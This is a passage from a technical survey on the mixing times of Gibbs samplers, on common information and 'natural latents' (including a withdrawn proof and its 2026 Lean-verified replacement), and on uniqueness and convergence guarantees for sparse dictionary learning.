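where $\lambda_1$ measures the pull towards that point in its weakest direction. If there is a second attracting point, the mixing time is at least $e^{cn}$ for some positive $c$.

Convergence guarantees for Gibbs sampling have proved difficult to apply to latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a model of text in which each document mixes several topics and each topic has its own word frequencies. The latent variable is the topic behind each word. Jonasson's *Slow mixing for Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (2017) appeared in a statistics journal, but the revised version, *Fast mixing for Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (2017), reverses the result and describes the earlier claim as erroneous.

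The corrected theorem concerns two documents of $m$ words each, a vocabulary of two words, and two topics with uniform priors. One vocabulary word makes up 30% of one document and 60% of the other. Jonasson bounds the mixing time from almost every starting point by a constant multiple of $m^2\log m$ single updates, or equivalently a constant multiple of $m\log m$ passes through the text.

The proof relies on a flat region of the posterior. Let the first word have frequency $u$ in topic A and $v$ in topic B. Any $u$ up to 0.3 and any $v$ from 0.6 upwards can reproduce both documents exactly, given the right mixture of topics in each. For example, topics with frequencies 0 and 1 fit as well as topics with frequencies 0.2 and 0.8. The sampler can move freely across this region because there are no regions of low probability to cross. Fast mixing is therefore not evidence of meaningful latent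 structure here, because the sampler converges quickly to a posterior that leaves the topics largely undetermined, however long the documents are.

The theorem's fast bound also requires that swapping the topic names not count as a different answer. Otherwise the sampler must also reach a mirror-image region in which the names are swapped. To get there, it must pass through a state where the two topics have the same word frequencies or one topic is empty. The best common frequency is 0.45, which makes the documents less probable by a factor of about $e^{0.092m}$, or about $10^{40}$ for documents of 1,000 words.

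For LDA in general, *Rapid mixing in unimodal landscapes and efficient simulated annealing for multimodal distributions* (2021) concludes that mixing takes exponentially long if a function describing the posterior landscape has more than one local maximum. Jonasson's 2026 paper distinguishes extra maxima that are only relabelled copies from those that are different answers. There is still no full analytic description of the landscape.

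Slow mixing can also affect just a few points. *Blocked Gibbs Sampling for Improved Convergence in Finite Mixture Models* (Swanson, 2024) considers two neighbouring outliers far from both clusters. When one outlier joins a cluster, it pulls the fitted component towards itself, which makes the other outlier more likely to join too. As the clusters move further away, the correlation between the two labels approaches 1. If both clusters are equally likely and the labels agree 99% of the time, the correlation is 0.98, and a sampler that redraws the labels separately needs 114 sweeps to bring the dependence on their starting values below 0.01. Swanson proposes drawing such labels jointly.

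### Where mixing is provably fast

The clearest positive results cover log-concave distributions, whose log-density curves downwards everywhere and so has a single peak. Let $n$ be the number of unknowns and $\kappa$ the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. Wadia (2024) proves in *A mixing time bound for Gibbs sampling from log-smooth log-concave distributions* that about $\kappa^2n^{7.5}$ single updates are enough, ignoring constants and logarithms. The starting distribution must be "warm", meaning that it gives no event more than a fixed multiple of its target probability. Wadia also reports independent work by Ascolani, Lavenant and Zanella that implies a bound proportional to $\kappa n$. With $\kappa=10$ and 100 unknowns, these expressions equal $10^{17}$ and 1,000. These theorems don't cover the posterior of a typical mixture model, which has several peaks.

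For hierarchical models, the number of sweeps needed can stay bounded as the data grow. Suppose a study covers $J$ hospitals whose individual success rates come from a common distribution with unknown parameters. The sampler alternates between updating the hospitals' rates and the common parameters. In *Dimension-free mixing times of Gibbs samplers for Bayesian hierarchical models*, Ascolani and Zanella (2023) prove that under suitable conditions the mixing time doesn't grow with $J$. The individual rates affect the common parameters only through a few summary statistics, whose number doesn't depend on $J$. The result holds with high probability for randomly generated data, and it too requires a warm start, which Ascolani and Zanella show how to construct for some of these models.

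Probit regression has explicit bounds. The model predicts a yes/no outcome $y_i$ from measurements $x_i$ through a latent score,

$$z_i\sim N(x_i^\top\beta,\,1),\qquad y_i=1\ \text{ if } z_i>0,$$

and the sampler alternates between the scores $z$ and the coefficients $\beta$. Ascolani and Zanella (2026) bound the number of sweeps in *Mixing times of data-augmentation Gibbs samplers for high-dimensional probit regression*. With a "g prior", which scales the uncertainty about $\beta$ to the measurements, the bound is

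$$(2+g)\,\log\frac{D_0}{\epsilon},$$

where $D_0$ is the KL divergence from the posterior at the start and $\epsilon$ is its target value. For $g=10$, $D_0=1000$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, this is about 138 sweeps, whatever the number of data points or coefficients.

Adding an intercept with a fixed prior variance $c$ replaces $2+g$ by approximately $2+cn$ for $n$ data points. With $c=1$ and $n=1000$, the bound rises to about 11,500 sweeps. The intercept shifts all the latent scores together, so under the prior its squared correlation with their average is $cn/(cn+1)$, or 0.999 here. The bounds cover the least favourable outcomes $y$, so the sampler may mix faster on a given data set.

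### Moving in one direction

Gibbs sampling can be slow on mixture models even when it has no region of low probability to cross. Ascolani, Manildo and Zanella (2026) illustrate this in *A fast non-reversible sampler for Bayesian mixture models* with 2,000 points from two overlapping groups, one holding 90% of the data. They started 100 runs from random labels and redrew one label at a time. After 300,000 updates, or 150 per point, most runs were still far from a 90:10 split. Progress is slow because each update may move a point either way, so the group sizes follow a random walk.

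Ascolani and colleagues' new sampler picks a pair of groups and keeps moving points from one to the other. It reverses direction only when it rejects a proposed move, and a correction in the acceptance rule keeps the posterior unchanged. On the same data, it reached the right region much sooner than the standard sampler. An analysis of the case without data suggests that convergence takes about $n$ steps instead of $n^2$. They also prove that, for the same amount of computation, the variance of the new sampler's long-run averages is at most about four times that of the standard sampler.

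The gain depends on long runs of accepted moves. The sampler would reject most moves into a region of very low probability and keep turning back, so it is unlikely to help much when such regions separate the distribution's peaks.

### What diagnostics can detect

A common check is to plot some quantity over a run and see whether it has stopped drifting. This detects slow drift, but not whether the sampler is stuck at the wrong peak. Jonasson notes that a sampler can mix quickly near each attracting point even though it takes exponentially long to leave. Its plots then look steady and draws a short time apart are nearly independent, as they would be in a run that had converged to the full posterior.

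Comparing several runs from scattered starts is a stronger test. If the variation between runs is larger than the variation within them, at least some have not converged. The 100 runs of Ascolani and colleagues made the failure of the standard sampler obvious, whereas a single run might have looked merely noisy. They plotted the size of the largest group, a sensible choice because it doesn't depend on the group names. Two runs that number the groups differently will give different values for "centre 1" even if both describe the mixture correctly.

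Agreement between runs is weaker evidence. Suppose each random start has a 5% chance of reaching the peak that holds most of the posterior probability, and otherwise reaches a single inferior peak. Ten runs will then all miss the main peak and agree with one another 60% of the time.

Another check is to run two copies of the sampler with shared random numbers, so that once the copies meet they stay together. If one copy starts from the posterior, the chance that they have not yet met bounds the other's distance from the posterior. In practice researchers cannot start a copy there, so they estimate meeting times from starts they can simulate, which may not include a rare start from which the sampler gets stuck.

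When runs disagree, pooling their draws doesn't correct the result, because the share of runs that end at each peak depends on the starting distribution and the basins of attraction, not on the posterior probabilities. Many practitioners keep only the best-scoring run, which turns the sampler into an optimiser with restarts. *Interdependent Gibbs Samplers* (2018) cautions that even a few hundred restarts may not improve the solution much.

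## Resampling as a way to find latents shared by all parts of the data

A Gibbs sampler that can't leave one region fails to explore a posterior, but what keeps it there can be exactly what a researcher is looking for. Suppose each document in a collection is in English or French, with equal probability, and names one animal in its first half and another in its second. Call these words $X_1$ and $X_2$, and suppose that within each language they are chosen evenly and independently. The joint probabilities then fall into two blocks:

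| $X_1$ \ $X_2$ | dog | cat | chien | chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **dog** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| **cat** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| **chien** | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| **chat** | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Redrawing the first word of the pair (dog, cat) given "cat" produces "dog" or "cat", never a French word. Redrawing the second word is restricted in the same way. After two redraws, the pair retains no information about the original words except their language, which never changes. The sampler therefore preserves a latent, the language, even though it uses only the table of word frequencies, which has no entry for language.

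### Common information

Péter Gács and János Körner gave this kind of shared latent a formal definition in 1973. As *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) explains, they looked for the most informative variable that someone could compute exactly from $X_1$ alone and also from $X_2$ alone. Information here means entropy, $H(X)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$, which is one bit for a fair coin flip. The common information is

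$$C_{GK}=\max_{f,g}H(f(X_1))\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(X_1)=g(X_2)\text{ with probability 1}.$$

We can show that the block label achieves this maximum by linking a value of $X_1$ to a value of $X_2$ whenever the two can occur together. If $f$ and $g$ always agree, their value can't change along a link, so it is constant on each set of values connected by chains of links. These sets are the blocks. The Gibbs sampler also moves only along links, so the block is all that it conserves. *Distributions Attaining Secret Key at a Rate of the Conditional Mutual Information* (2015) shows that the best common variable is unique apart from relabelling, and that every other common variable is a function of it.

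In the example, the common information and the mutual information $I(X_1;X_2)$ are both one bit. Mutual information is the number of bits by which learning one variable reduces the entropy of the other. According to *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (2023), the two quantities are equal only when the variables are independent within each block, and the common information is zero when the table has no block structure.

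This makes the definition fragile. "Lion" has the same spelling in English and French, so if even one document in a billion mentions a lion, the sampler can go from (dog, lion) to (chien, lion), the blocks join, and the common information falls from one bit to zero. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) notes that two variables can be highly correlated and still have nothing explicitly in common. Collecting long sequences of such pairs does not change this.

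### When the blocks leak

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ now be fair bits that disagree with probability $\delta$. Each redraw copies the other bit with probability $1-\delta$ and switches to the opposite value with probability $\delta$. After $t$ alternating redraws, the correlation with the starting value is

$$(1-2\delta)^t.$$

For $\delta=0.1$ it falls below 0.01 after 21 redraws, and for $\delta=0.001$ after about 2,300. The common information is zero in both cases, but the decay rate distinguishes a loosely shared bit from one that is almost perfectly shared. Slow mixing is a problem for posterior sampling, but here it indicates a shared latent.

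*Abstractions as Redundant Information* (Wentworth, 2022) proposes using resampling to define which high-level concepts summarize a system well. The procedure is a Gibbs sampler that redraws one randomly chosen variable at a time. Any information about the initial values that survives many steps must be present in many places. For example, the rotation speed of a spinning gear can be estimated from any small patch of metal, so redrawing one patch preserves it, while information about the jiggling of individual atoms is quickly lost. Wentworth argues that distant parts of the system are independent given the quantities that resampling conserves.

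Choosing how long to run the procedure is a problem. In one of Wentworth's examples, someone has measured a stick many times with independent errors. The sampler alternately redraws the length given the measurements and the measurements given the length. With $N$ measurements, errors of standard deviation $\sigma$ and a flat prior, the length drifts by about $\sigma\sqrt{2T/N}$ over $T$ sweeps. For 10,000 measurements with errors of 1 cm, the drift is 0.14 cm after 100 sweeps and 14 cm after a million, so the length counts as conserved over the short run but not the long one.

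Wentworth takes the number of variables to infinity but leaves the order of the limits for a future mathematician to work out, and calls this standard of proof "physics-level rigor". A commenter on the post objects that a finite system generally conserves nothing in the long run, and that Wentworth doesn't show that a compact summary exists in any realistic setting. The commenter also points out that redrawing a variable requires a probability distribution. Because that distribution belongs to an observer's model of the world, different observers might find different abstractions.

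### Natural latents

Later work replaces the infinite process with conditions on the latent itself. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent $\Lambda$ natural if it explains the dependence between parts of the data and can be read off from each part alone. With two parts and an error tolerance $\epsilon$, the conditions are

$$\text{mediation:}\quad I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)\le\epsilon,$$

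$$\text{redundancy:}\quad I(\Lambda;X_2\mid X_1)\le\epsilon,\qquad I(\Lambda;X_1\mid X_2)\le\epsilon.$$

Here $I(A;B\mid C)$ is the information that $A$ gives about $B$ once $C$ is known. Mediation requires the latent to include everything the parts share, and redundancy requires it to leave out anything that only one part reveals.

These conditions define a stochastic natural latent, which may contain random noise. Appending an independent coin flip to the language label changes none of the three quantities. A deterministic natural latent must instead satisfy

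$$H(\Lambda\mid X_1)\le\epsilon,\qquad H(\Lambda\mid X_2)\le\epsilon$$

in addition to mediation. The coin flip violates this by a full bit. Wentworth and Lorell use the deterministic version in their 2025 paper.

Their central theorem compares two latents over the same data. Let $\Lambda$ satisfy mediation to within $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$, and let $\Lambda'$ satisfy deterministic redundancy to within $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$. Then $\Lambda$ almost determines $\Lambda'$:

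$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)\le\epsilon_{\text{med}}+2\epsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams, but for two variables a few lines of algebra are enough, in the spirit of *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*:

$$\begin{aligned}H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)&=H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda,X_1)+I(\Lambda';X_1\mid\Lambda)\\&\le\epsilon_{\text{red}}+I(\Lambda',X_2;X_1\mid\Lambda)\\&=\epsilon_{\text{red}}+I(X_2;X_1\mid\Lambda)+I(\Lambda';X_1\mid\Lambda,X_2)\\&\le\epsilon_{\text{red}}+\epsilon_{\text{med}}+\epsilon_{\text{red}}.\end{aligned}$$

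The final term is at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ because $X_2$ alone leaves $\Lambda'$ with no more entropy than that.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, records whether heads or tails came up more often, and flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. Given the second batch, the first batch's majority has only 0.058 bits of entropy left, because the two batches are likely to have different majorities only if the coin is nearly fair. The theorem then implies that the bias determines the first batch's majority to within about 0.12 bits.

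If two latents both satisfy all the conditions, the theorem applies in both directions, so each almost determines the other. A natural latent is therefore unique up to relabelling when the errors are zero, and approximately so when they are small.

Uniqueness also lets two agents, Alice and Bob, translate between different latents for the same data. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the data, divide it into the same two parts, and each use a latent that mediates between those parts. Alice can then be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever he chose, if and only if hers is natural. The "if" direction follows from the theorem. For the converse, Bob might use $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, since either one mediates trivially, so Alice's latent must be computable from each.

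This answers the third of the four questions about convergence, whether only one latent fits, assuming that the distribution of the data is already known. The other three, including whether any procedure working from a finite sample would find the latent, need separate arguments.

The theorem also allows more changes to the latent than an interpretability researcher would consider harmless. Suppose every paragraph of a text reveals both whether the text is French and whether it is formal. The natural latent then has four values, one for each combination, and any renaming of the four is equally good. The conditions determine what information the latent contains but don't split it into a "French" feature and a "formal" feature.

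Many data sets have no natural latent. In the exact case, one exists only if the parts are independent given some quantity that each part determines. For two parts, this condition holds exactly when their common information equals their mutual information. With three or more parts, a natural latent can also fail to exist because some information is shared by only some of the parts. If one author wrote the first two chapters of a book and another wrote the third, the first author's habits link the first two chapters but are absent from the third. A latent must include those habits to satisfy mediation, but then it fails redundancy. Such partial sharing is probably common in real text.

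### Redrawing everything once

The conditions test a proposed latent but don't produce one. The researchers behind natural latents found a construction that does, using a single round of resampling. Given data $X=(X_1,\dots,X_n)$, it redraws every variable at once, each from its distribution given the original values of all the others:

$$P(X'=x'\mid X=x)=\prod_i P(X_i=x_i'\mid X_j=x_j\text{ for all }j\neq i).$$

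The whole redrawn data set $X'$ is the latent. If a document contains three French animal names, $X'$ is three newly drawn French animal names. Apart from noise, $X'$ carries only the language of the original words.

The guarantee is relative to the best latent available. Suppose that some latent over at least three variables has mediation error $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ and that each single variable satisfies redundancy to within $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$. Then the redundancy error of $X'$ is at most

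$$9\epsilon_{\text{med}}+7\epsilon_{\text{red}},$$

and its mediation error is no larger than its redundancy error. A failure is therefore informative: if $X'$ turns out to be a poor natural latent, no very good one exists. The proof needs three variables because it begins by showing that any one variable approximately mediates between two others.

The researchers tested the construction on 24 noisy measurements of a quantity $\theta$, with a standard normal prior on $\theta$ and errors of standard deviation 0.5. They compared $\theta$ itself with $X'$, measuring the errors in bits:

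| Error | $\theta$ | $X'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 0 | 0.001 |
| Redundancy, one measurement against all 24 | 2.139 | 2.131 |
| Redundancy, 23 measurements against all 24 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

The redrawn data do about as well as the true latent, although the construction uses only the covariances of the measurements. This is a weak test of the theorem, which allows a redundancy error of about 15 bits. $\theta$ is also a poor natural latent here if it has to be recoverable from each measurement alone. One measurement leaves a standard deviation of 0.45 in $\theta$, while all 24 leave 0.10, and this ratio of 4.4 accounts for the 2.14 bits.

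The usual remedy is to group the measurements into a few large parts. With two halves of 12, the redundancy error of $\theta$ drops to 0.49 bits, but more measurements would not reduce it to zero, because half of the measurements always leave about $\sqrt2$ times the uncertainty of the whole set, a difference of half a bit. The information that the two halves share keeps growing with more measurements, so the redundancy error of a continuous quantity can be small relative to that shared information, but not close to zero.

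### A proof withdrawn and replaced

The construction produces a stochastic latent, while the translation theorem above uses a deterministic one. In the exact case, the noise is easy to remove. For example, the language label with a coin flip attached becomes deterministic when the flip is deleted. For the approximate case, Wentworth and Lorell offered a bounty in April 2025 for a proof that a stochastic natural latent with small errors always implies a deterministic one with comparably small errors. They published their own proof that August, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, with an error factor of 9.

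The proof depended on a theorem from a companion post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025). The theorem concerns a latent $\Lambda$ that satisfies both redundancy conditions to within $\epsilon$, and a new latent $\Lambda'$ drawn from $P(\Lambda\mid X_2)$. Because the draw uses only $X_2$, $I(\Lambda';X_1\mid X_2)=0$. The post claimed that $I(\Lambda';X_2\mid X_1)\le9\epsilon$ also holds.

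The argument first replaced the latent by a blank most of the time, which shrinks all the errors by the same factor, so that only tiny errors needed attention. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ that are very close, the KL divergence is approximately a squared distance,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)\approx2\sum_x\Big(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)}\Big)^2.$$

The proof then bounded the distance between the relevant distributions by the sum of three distances, each at most the distance corresponding to an error of $\epsilon$. The total is therefore at most three times that distance, and the squared total is at most 9 times its square.

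Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen spent about 20 hours working through the proof, hoping to improve the bound, before they found the flaw, as they recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). The approximation is valid only when the ratio of $P(x)$ to $Q(x)$ is close to 1, and the shrinking step makes both probabilities small without changing their ratio. If an outcome has probability $100z$ under $P$ and $z$ under $Q$, the true divergence is about 2.2 times the approximation however small $z$ becomes, and the discrepancy grows without bound as the ratio increases.

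The theorem itself was false. Harwood and Gillen found a case in which the error grew more than tenfold and then, with Lorell's help, cases in which it grew without bound. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their searches but had mistaken them for numerical error, as Gillen did at first. The proof that relied on the theorem now carries a notice that one step was invalid and they couldn't repair it.

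Wentworth and Lorell did salvage a weaker result, which they call chainability. Take a value of $X_2$, draw an $X_1$ to go with it, and draw a latent from that $X_1$. This defines a new joint distribution $R$ of data and latent, and

$$D(P\,\|\,R)\le I(\Lambda;X_2\mid X_1)+I(\Lambda;X_1\mid X_2).$$

The error from applying both redundancy approximations in turn is at most the sum of their separate errors. To prove this, let $S$ be the distribution in which the latent depends on $X_2$ alone. Then $D(P\,\|\,R)=D(P\,\|\,S)+D(S\,\|\,R)$. The first term equals $I(\Lambda;X_1\mid X_2)$, and the second is at most $I(\Lambda;X_2\mid X_1)$ because averaging over $X_1$ can't increase a KL divergence. This does not prove the withdrawn theorem, which measured the error from the resampled distribution instead of the original one.

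Harwood and Gillen approached the conjecture from the other side, by asking how bad the best deterministic latent can be. A constant latent has no redundancy error and a mediation error of $I(X_1;X_2)$. A copy of $X_1$ mediates perfectly, and its only error is $H(X_1\mid X_2)$. A copy of $X_2$ has error $H(X_2\mid X_1)$. The best deterministic latent therefore has an error of at most

$$\min\big[I(X_1;X_2),\;H(X_1\mid X_2),\;H(X_2\mid X_1)\big].$$

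For two fair bits that disagree 10% of the time, copying costs 0.47 bits and the constant costs 0.53.

The conjecture would follow if every stochastic latent had an error of at least some fixed fraction of this minimum. A commenter showed that this condition doesn't always hold. If two strings of $2k$ random bits share their first $k$ bits and are otherwise independent, the shared half is a natural latent with zero error, but all three quantities in the bound equal $k$ bits. In Harwood and Gillen's numerical searches over variables with two or three values, the best deterministic latent was never more than about 1.82 times as bad as the best stochastic one, so they still expected the conjecture to be true.

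It is. Lorell (2026), in *Redux: (∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, announced a proof on 11 August 2026, after about a month of working with language models to write it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. For any two variables with finitely many values, there is a function $\Gamma$ of the data such that every latent $\Lambda$ satisfies

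$$\begin{aligned}&I(X_1;X_2\mid\Gamma)+H(\Gamma\mid X_1)+H(\Gamma\mid X_2)\\&\quad\le C\,\big[I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)+I(\Lambda;X_1\mid X_2)+I(\Lambda;X_2\mid X_1)\big],\end{aligned}$$

where $C$ is the same for all distributions. Lorell's proof gave $C=1771$. Further Lean proofs posted in the comments lowered this to 698 and then to 96, and another showed that $C$ must be at least 1.948, slightly above anything the earlier searches had found. A commenter also posted a version for any number of variables, with a bound that depends on how many there are.

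The size of the factor $C$ matters in practice. For two yes/no variables, a constant latent has error $I(X_1;X_2)$ and a copy of $X_1$ has error $H(X_1\mid X_2)$. These errors add up to $H(X_1)$, which is at most one bit, so the better of the two latents never has an error above 0.5 bits. With $C=96$, the theorem improves on this only if some stochastic latent has a total error below about 0.005 bits.

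The sum of errors can't be replaced by a separate limit on each error. A counterexample in the comments, credited to the AI model Claude Opus 5, uses two bits that sometimes disagree and a latent that reveals $X_1$ with a small probability $\lambda$ and is otherwise blank. This latent's mediation error is slightly below that of the constant latent, and its redundancy error is tiny. A deterministic latent that mediates at least as well can't be constant, and every non-constant one has a redundancy error at least $1/\lambda$ times as large. The random latent avoids this because it can mix revealing $X_1$ with staying blank in any proportion, which a deterministic latent can't do.

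The current proof shows that a good deterministic latent exists but doesn't give a practical way to find it, so Lorell still hopes for a constructive proof. Trying every function is easy for two yes/no variables, because their joint table has only four cells, which can be grouped in 15 ways. If each variable has ten values, the table has 100 cells, which can be grouped in about $5\times10^{115}$ ways.

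## Dictionary learning by alternating steps

A natural latent captures the information that parts of the data share, but it doesn't split that information into separate features. Dictionary learning does, by assuming that each data point combines only a few features. Let the columns of a matrix $X$ be data points with $d$ entries each. The task is to find

$$X=DY,$$

where the $K$ columns of $D$ are atoms of length one and each column of $Y$ is a code with at most $m$ non-zero entries. If $K$ is larger than $d$, the dictionary is overcomplete.

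Without the limit on non-zero entries, any rotated dictionary would fit equally well. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) prove that for $m<K$, an invertible matrix that turns every $m$-sparse code into another $m$-sparse code can only reorder and rescale the entries. Sparsity therefore removes the rotation ambiguity if the data contain enough different codes.

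### When only one sparse answer exists

A data point may have several sparse codes even when the dictionary is known. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms. If two different $m$-sparse codes $y$ and $y'$ give the same point, then $D(y-y')=0$, and $y-y'$ has at most $2m$ non-zero entries. So if the spark is greater than $2m$, no point has two such codes. For example, suppose the atoms are $(1,0)$, $(0.5,0.87)$ and $(-0.5,0.87)$. The third is the second minus the first, so the spark is 3, which guarantees unique codes for $m=1$ but not for $m=2$.

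Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) note in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that almost every dictionary has a large enough spark when $d\ge 2m$. But computing the spark is NP-hard, and a dictionary can pass the spark test even when some of its atoms are nearly dependent, in which case a little noise could change the code completely.

Coherence is easier to compute. It is the largest overlap between two atoms,

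$$\mu=\max_{i\ne j}|d_i^\top d_j|.$$

If $(2m-1)\mu<1$, the spark is greater than $2m$. Otherwise, $Dz=0$ for some non-zero $z$ with at most $2m$ non-zero entries. If $z_i$ is the largest entry in size, multiplying by $d_i^\top$ gives $|z_i|\le(2m-1)\mu|z_i|$, which is impossible because $(2m-1)\mu<1$. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) give the looser condition $(m-1)\mu<1$ in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*. This condition is too weak, because the three atoms above satisfy it with $\mu=0.5$ and $m=2$ but do not have unique codes.

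The restricted isometry property (RIP) also deals with noise. It requires

$$(1-\delta)\|y\|^2\le\|Dy\|^2\le(1+\delta)\|y\|^2$$

for every sufficiently sparse $y$. If this holds for all $2m$-sparse vectors with $\delta=0.1$, two $m$-sparse codes that rebuild points a distance $\epsilon$ apart differ by at most $1.06\epsilon$. Verifying it means checking every set of $2m$ atoms, so Nelson and colleagues check an approximate version only on the combinations that occur in the data.

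When the dictionary is unknown too, the data must also include enough points from enough different combinations of atoms. For example, points that combine atoms 1 and 2 fill a plane, and points that combine atoms 1 and 3 fill another. The two planes meet in a line that gives the direction of atom 1. Hillar and Sommer prove that if the spark is greater than $2m$, then $m+1$ random codes for each combination of $m$ atoms determine the dictionary. With 100 atoms and $m=5$, that is about 450 million data points.

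Garfinkle and Hillar need far fewer combinations. A set of combinations suffices if each atom is the only one common to all the combinations that contain it, and every atom appears in the same number of combinations. If 100 atoms form a ten-by-ten grid, the ten rows and ten columns are enough. But the theorem requires about $10^{14}$ points per combination, because its counting argument has to exclude every competing dictionary. Real data sets probably need far fewer points.

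Their theorem also tolerates small noise and a dictionary that is too large. If each atom appears in $r$ combinations and the researcher fits $\bar K$ atoms instead of $K$, at least

$$K-(r-1)(\bar K-K)$$

of the true atoms are in the result, up to an error proportional to the noise. In the grid example, fitting 110 atoms guarantees 90 of the original 100, and fitting 200 guarantees none.

### Atoms that always appear together

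If atoms $d_1$ and $d_2$ are always active together, every subspace that contains one also contains the other, and intersecting subspaces never isolates either of them. For any invertible two-by-two matrix $M$,

$$\begin{pmatrix}d_1&d_2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}y_1\\y_2\end{pmatrix}=\Big[\begin{pmatrix}d_1&d_2\end{pmatrix}M\Big]\Big[M^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}y_1\\y_2\end{pmatrix}\Big],$$

and the new code still has at most two non-zero entries. Any two distinct mixtures of the atoms therefore fit as well as the atoms themselves.

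A penalty on the size of the code can make matters worse. Suppose that $d_1$ and $d_2$ are perpendicular, that both amounts are positive, and that neither is ever more than twice the other. Consider the mixtures

$$e_1=\frac{2d_1+d_2}{\sqrt5},\qquad e_2=\frac{d_1+2d_2}{\sqrt5}.$$

The mixtures $e_1$ and $e_2$ rebuild every such point with non-negative amounts. For example, $3d_1+3d_2$ becomes $2.24e_1+2.24e_2$. This lowers the sum of the amounts from 6 to 4.47, and the sum falls by the same 25% for every other such point. A method that minimises this sum will therefore choose the mixtures instead of the true atoms, however much data it has. If the ratio of the two amounts never changes, a single merged atom can replace both.

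If some points contain $d_1$ without $d_2$ and others contain $d_2$ without $d_1$, the true atoms need fewer non-zero entries than the mixtures, which need an extra entry at those points. Both kinds of point are necessary. If $d_2$ never appears without $d_1$, any multiple of $d_1$ can be added to $d_2$ without increasing the number of non-zero entries. Even when both kinds exist, the mixtures still have the lower total penalty if only one point in a thousand contains one atom without the other. The uniqueness theorems apply to the number of non-zero entries, not to this penalty.

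### How the algorithms alternate

Each pass of a standard algorithm has a code step and a dictionary step. Finding the best $m$-sparse code is NP-hard in general, so the code step uses one of several approximations:

- Thresholding keeps the $m$ atoms that overlap most with the data point and fits their amounts by least squares.
- Orthogonal matching pursuit adds one atom at a time, always the one that best matches the part of the point not yet explained.
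- The $\ell_1$ approach minimises the sum of the absolute values of the entries, which is a convex problem.

For the dictionary step, the method of optimal directions (MOD) holds the codes fixed and solves for all the atoms at once by least squares,

$$D\leftarrow XY^\top(YY^\top)^{-1},$$

then rescales each atom to length one. K-SVD updates one atom at a time. It takes the data points that use the atom, subtracts what all the other atoms contribute to them, and finds the single direction that best explains the remainder. That direction becomes the new atom, and K-SVD updates the atom's amounts at the same time while leaving the pattern of zeros unchanged. Online dictionary learning takes one gradient step with a separate step size for each atom. Ruetz and Schnass (2023), in *Convergence of alternating minimisation algorithms for dictionary learning*, show that this is almost the same as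 a cheap approximation to K-SVD.

Because the code step is only approximate, the reconstruction error can rise from one pass to the next. Even with exact steps, the procedure could stop at a partial minimum.

### Guarantees near the true dictionary

Suppose the data come from a true dictionary $D^*$ with codes $Y^*$, and the current codes are $\hat Y$. The MOD update is then

$$D^*\,Y^*\hat Y^\top(\hat Y\hat Y^\top)^{-1}.$$

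Ruetz and Schnass explain that if the code step finds the right atoms for each point, and the amounts have random signs, the products of different atoms' amounts average to roughly zero. Both $Y^*\hat Y^\top$ and $\hat Y\hat Y^\top$ are then nearly diagonal, so the update returns approximately the true atoms but with the wrong lengths, which the rescaling corrects. Finding the right atoms in the code step is the hard part, and it requires a dictionary that is already roughly correct.

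Agarwal, Anandkumar and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries via Alternating Minimization*, prove local convergence for $\ell_1$ coding followed by the MOD update. Their algorithm also sets small entries of the codes to zero and tightens its error tolerance at every pass. If each starting atom is within

$$\frac{1}{2592\,m^2}$$

of its true counterpart, the bound on the error at least halves with each pass. The theorem assumes noiseless data, active atoms drawn uniformly at random, and an RIP constant below 0.1 for $2m$-sparse codes. It also needs about $K^2$ data points, up to a logarithmic factor, and a value of $m$ below a constant times $d^{1/6}$.

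For $m=10$ the starting error can be at most 0.000004, while two random directions are about 1.4 apart. The constants in the sparsity condition are more extreme and, taken literally, require data points with more than 160 billion entries when $m=2$. The theorem's scaling with $m$ and $K$ is more informative than its constants.

Such an accurate start has to come from another method. *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Agarwal, Anandkumar and Netrapalli, 2013) groups data points that appear to share an atom and estimates the atom from each group. Combining this start with the alternation gives a complete guarantee, but only for $m$ up to about the smaller of $d^{1/9}$ and $K^{1/8}$.

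Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015), in *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, came much closer to the limits of the problem. Their initialisation resembles the spectral start for phase retrieval. It picks two data points $u$ and $v$ and computes the leading direction of

$$\sum_x\langle x,u\rangle\langle x,v\rangle\,xx^\top.$$

If $u$ and $v$ share exactly one atom, the points that contain this atom receive large weights of a consistent sign, so the leading direction lies close to that atom. Repeating this for many pairs collects the whole dictionary, and the user doesn't need to know $K$ in advance. The starting error is below a constant divided by $\log d$, which is small enough for the alternating method to shrink it by a fixed factor at each pass.

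Arora and colleagues' guarantee covers codes with up to about $\sqrt d/\log d$ active atoms when the coherence is near $1/\sqrt d$. This is within a logarithmic factor of the number at which unique recovery fails for incoherent dictionaries in general, and they report that alternating minimisation doesn't seem to work much beyond it in practice.

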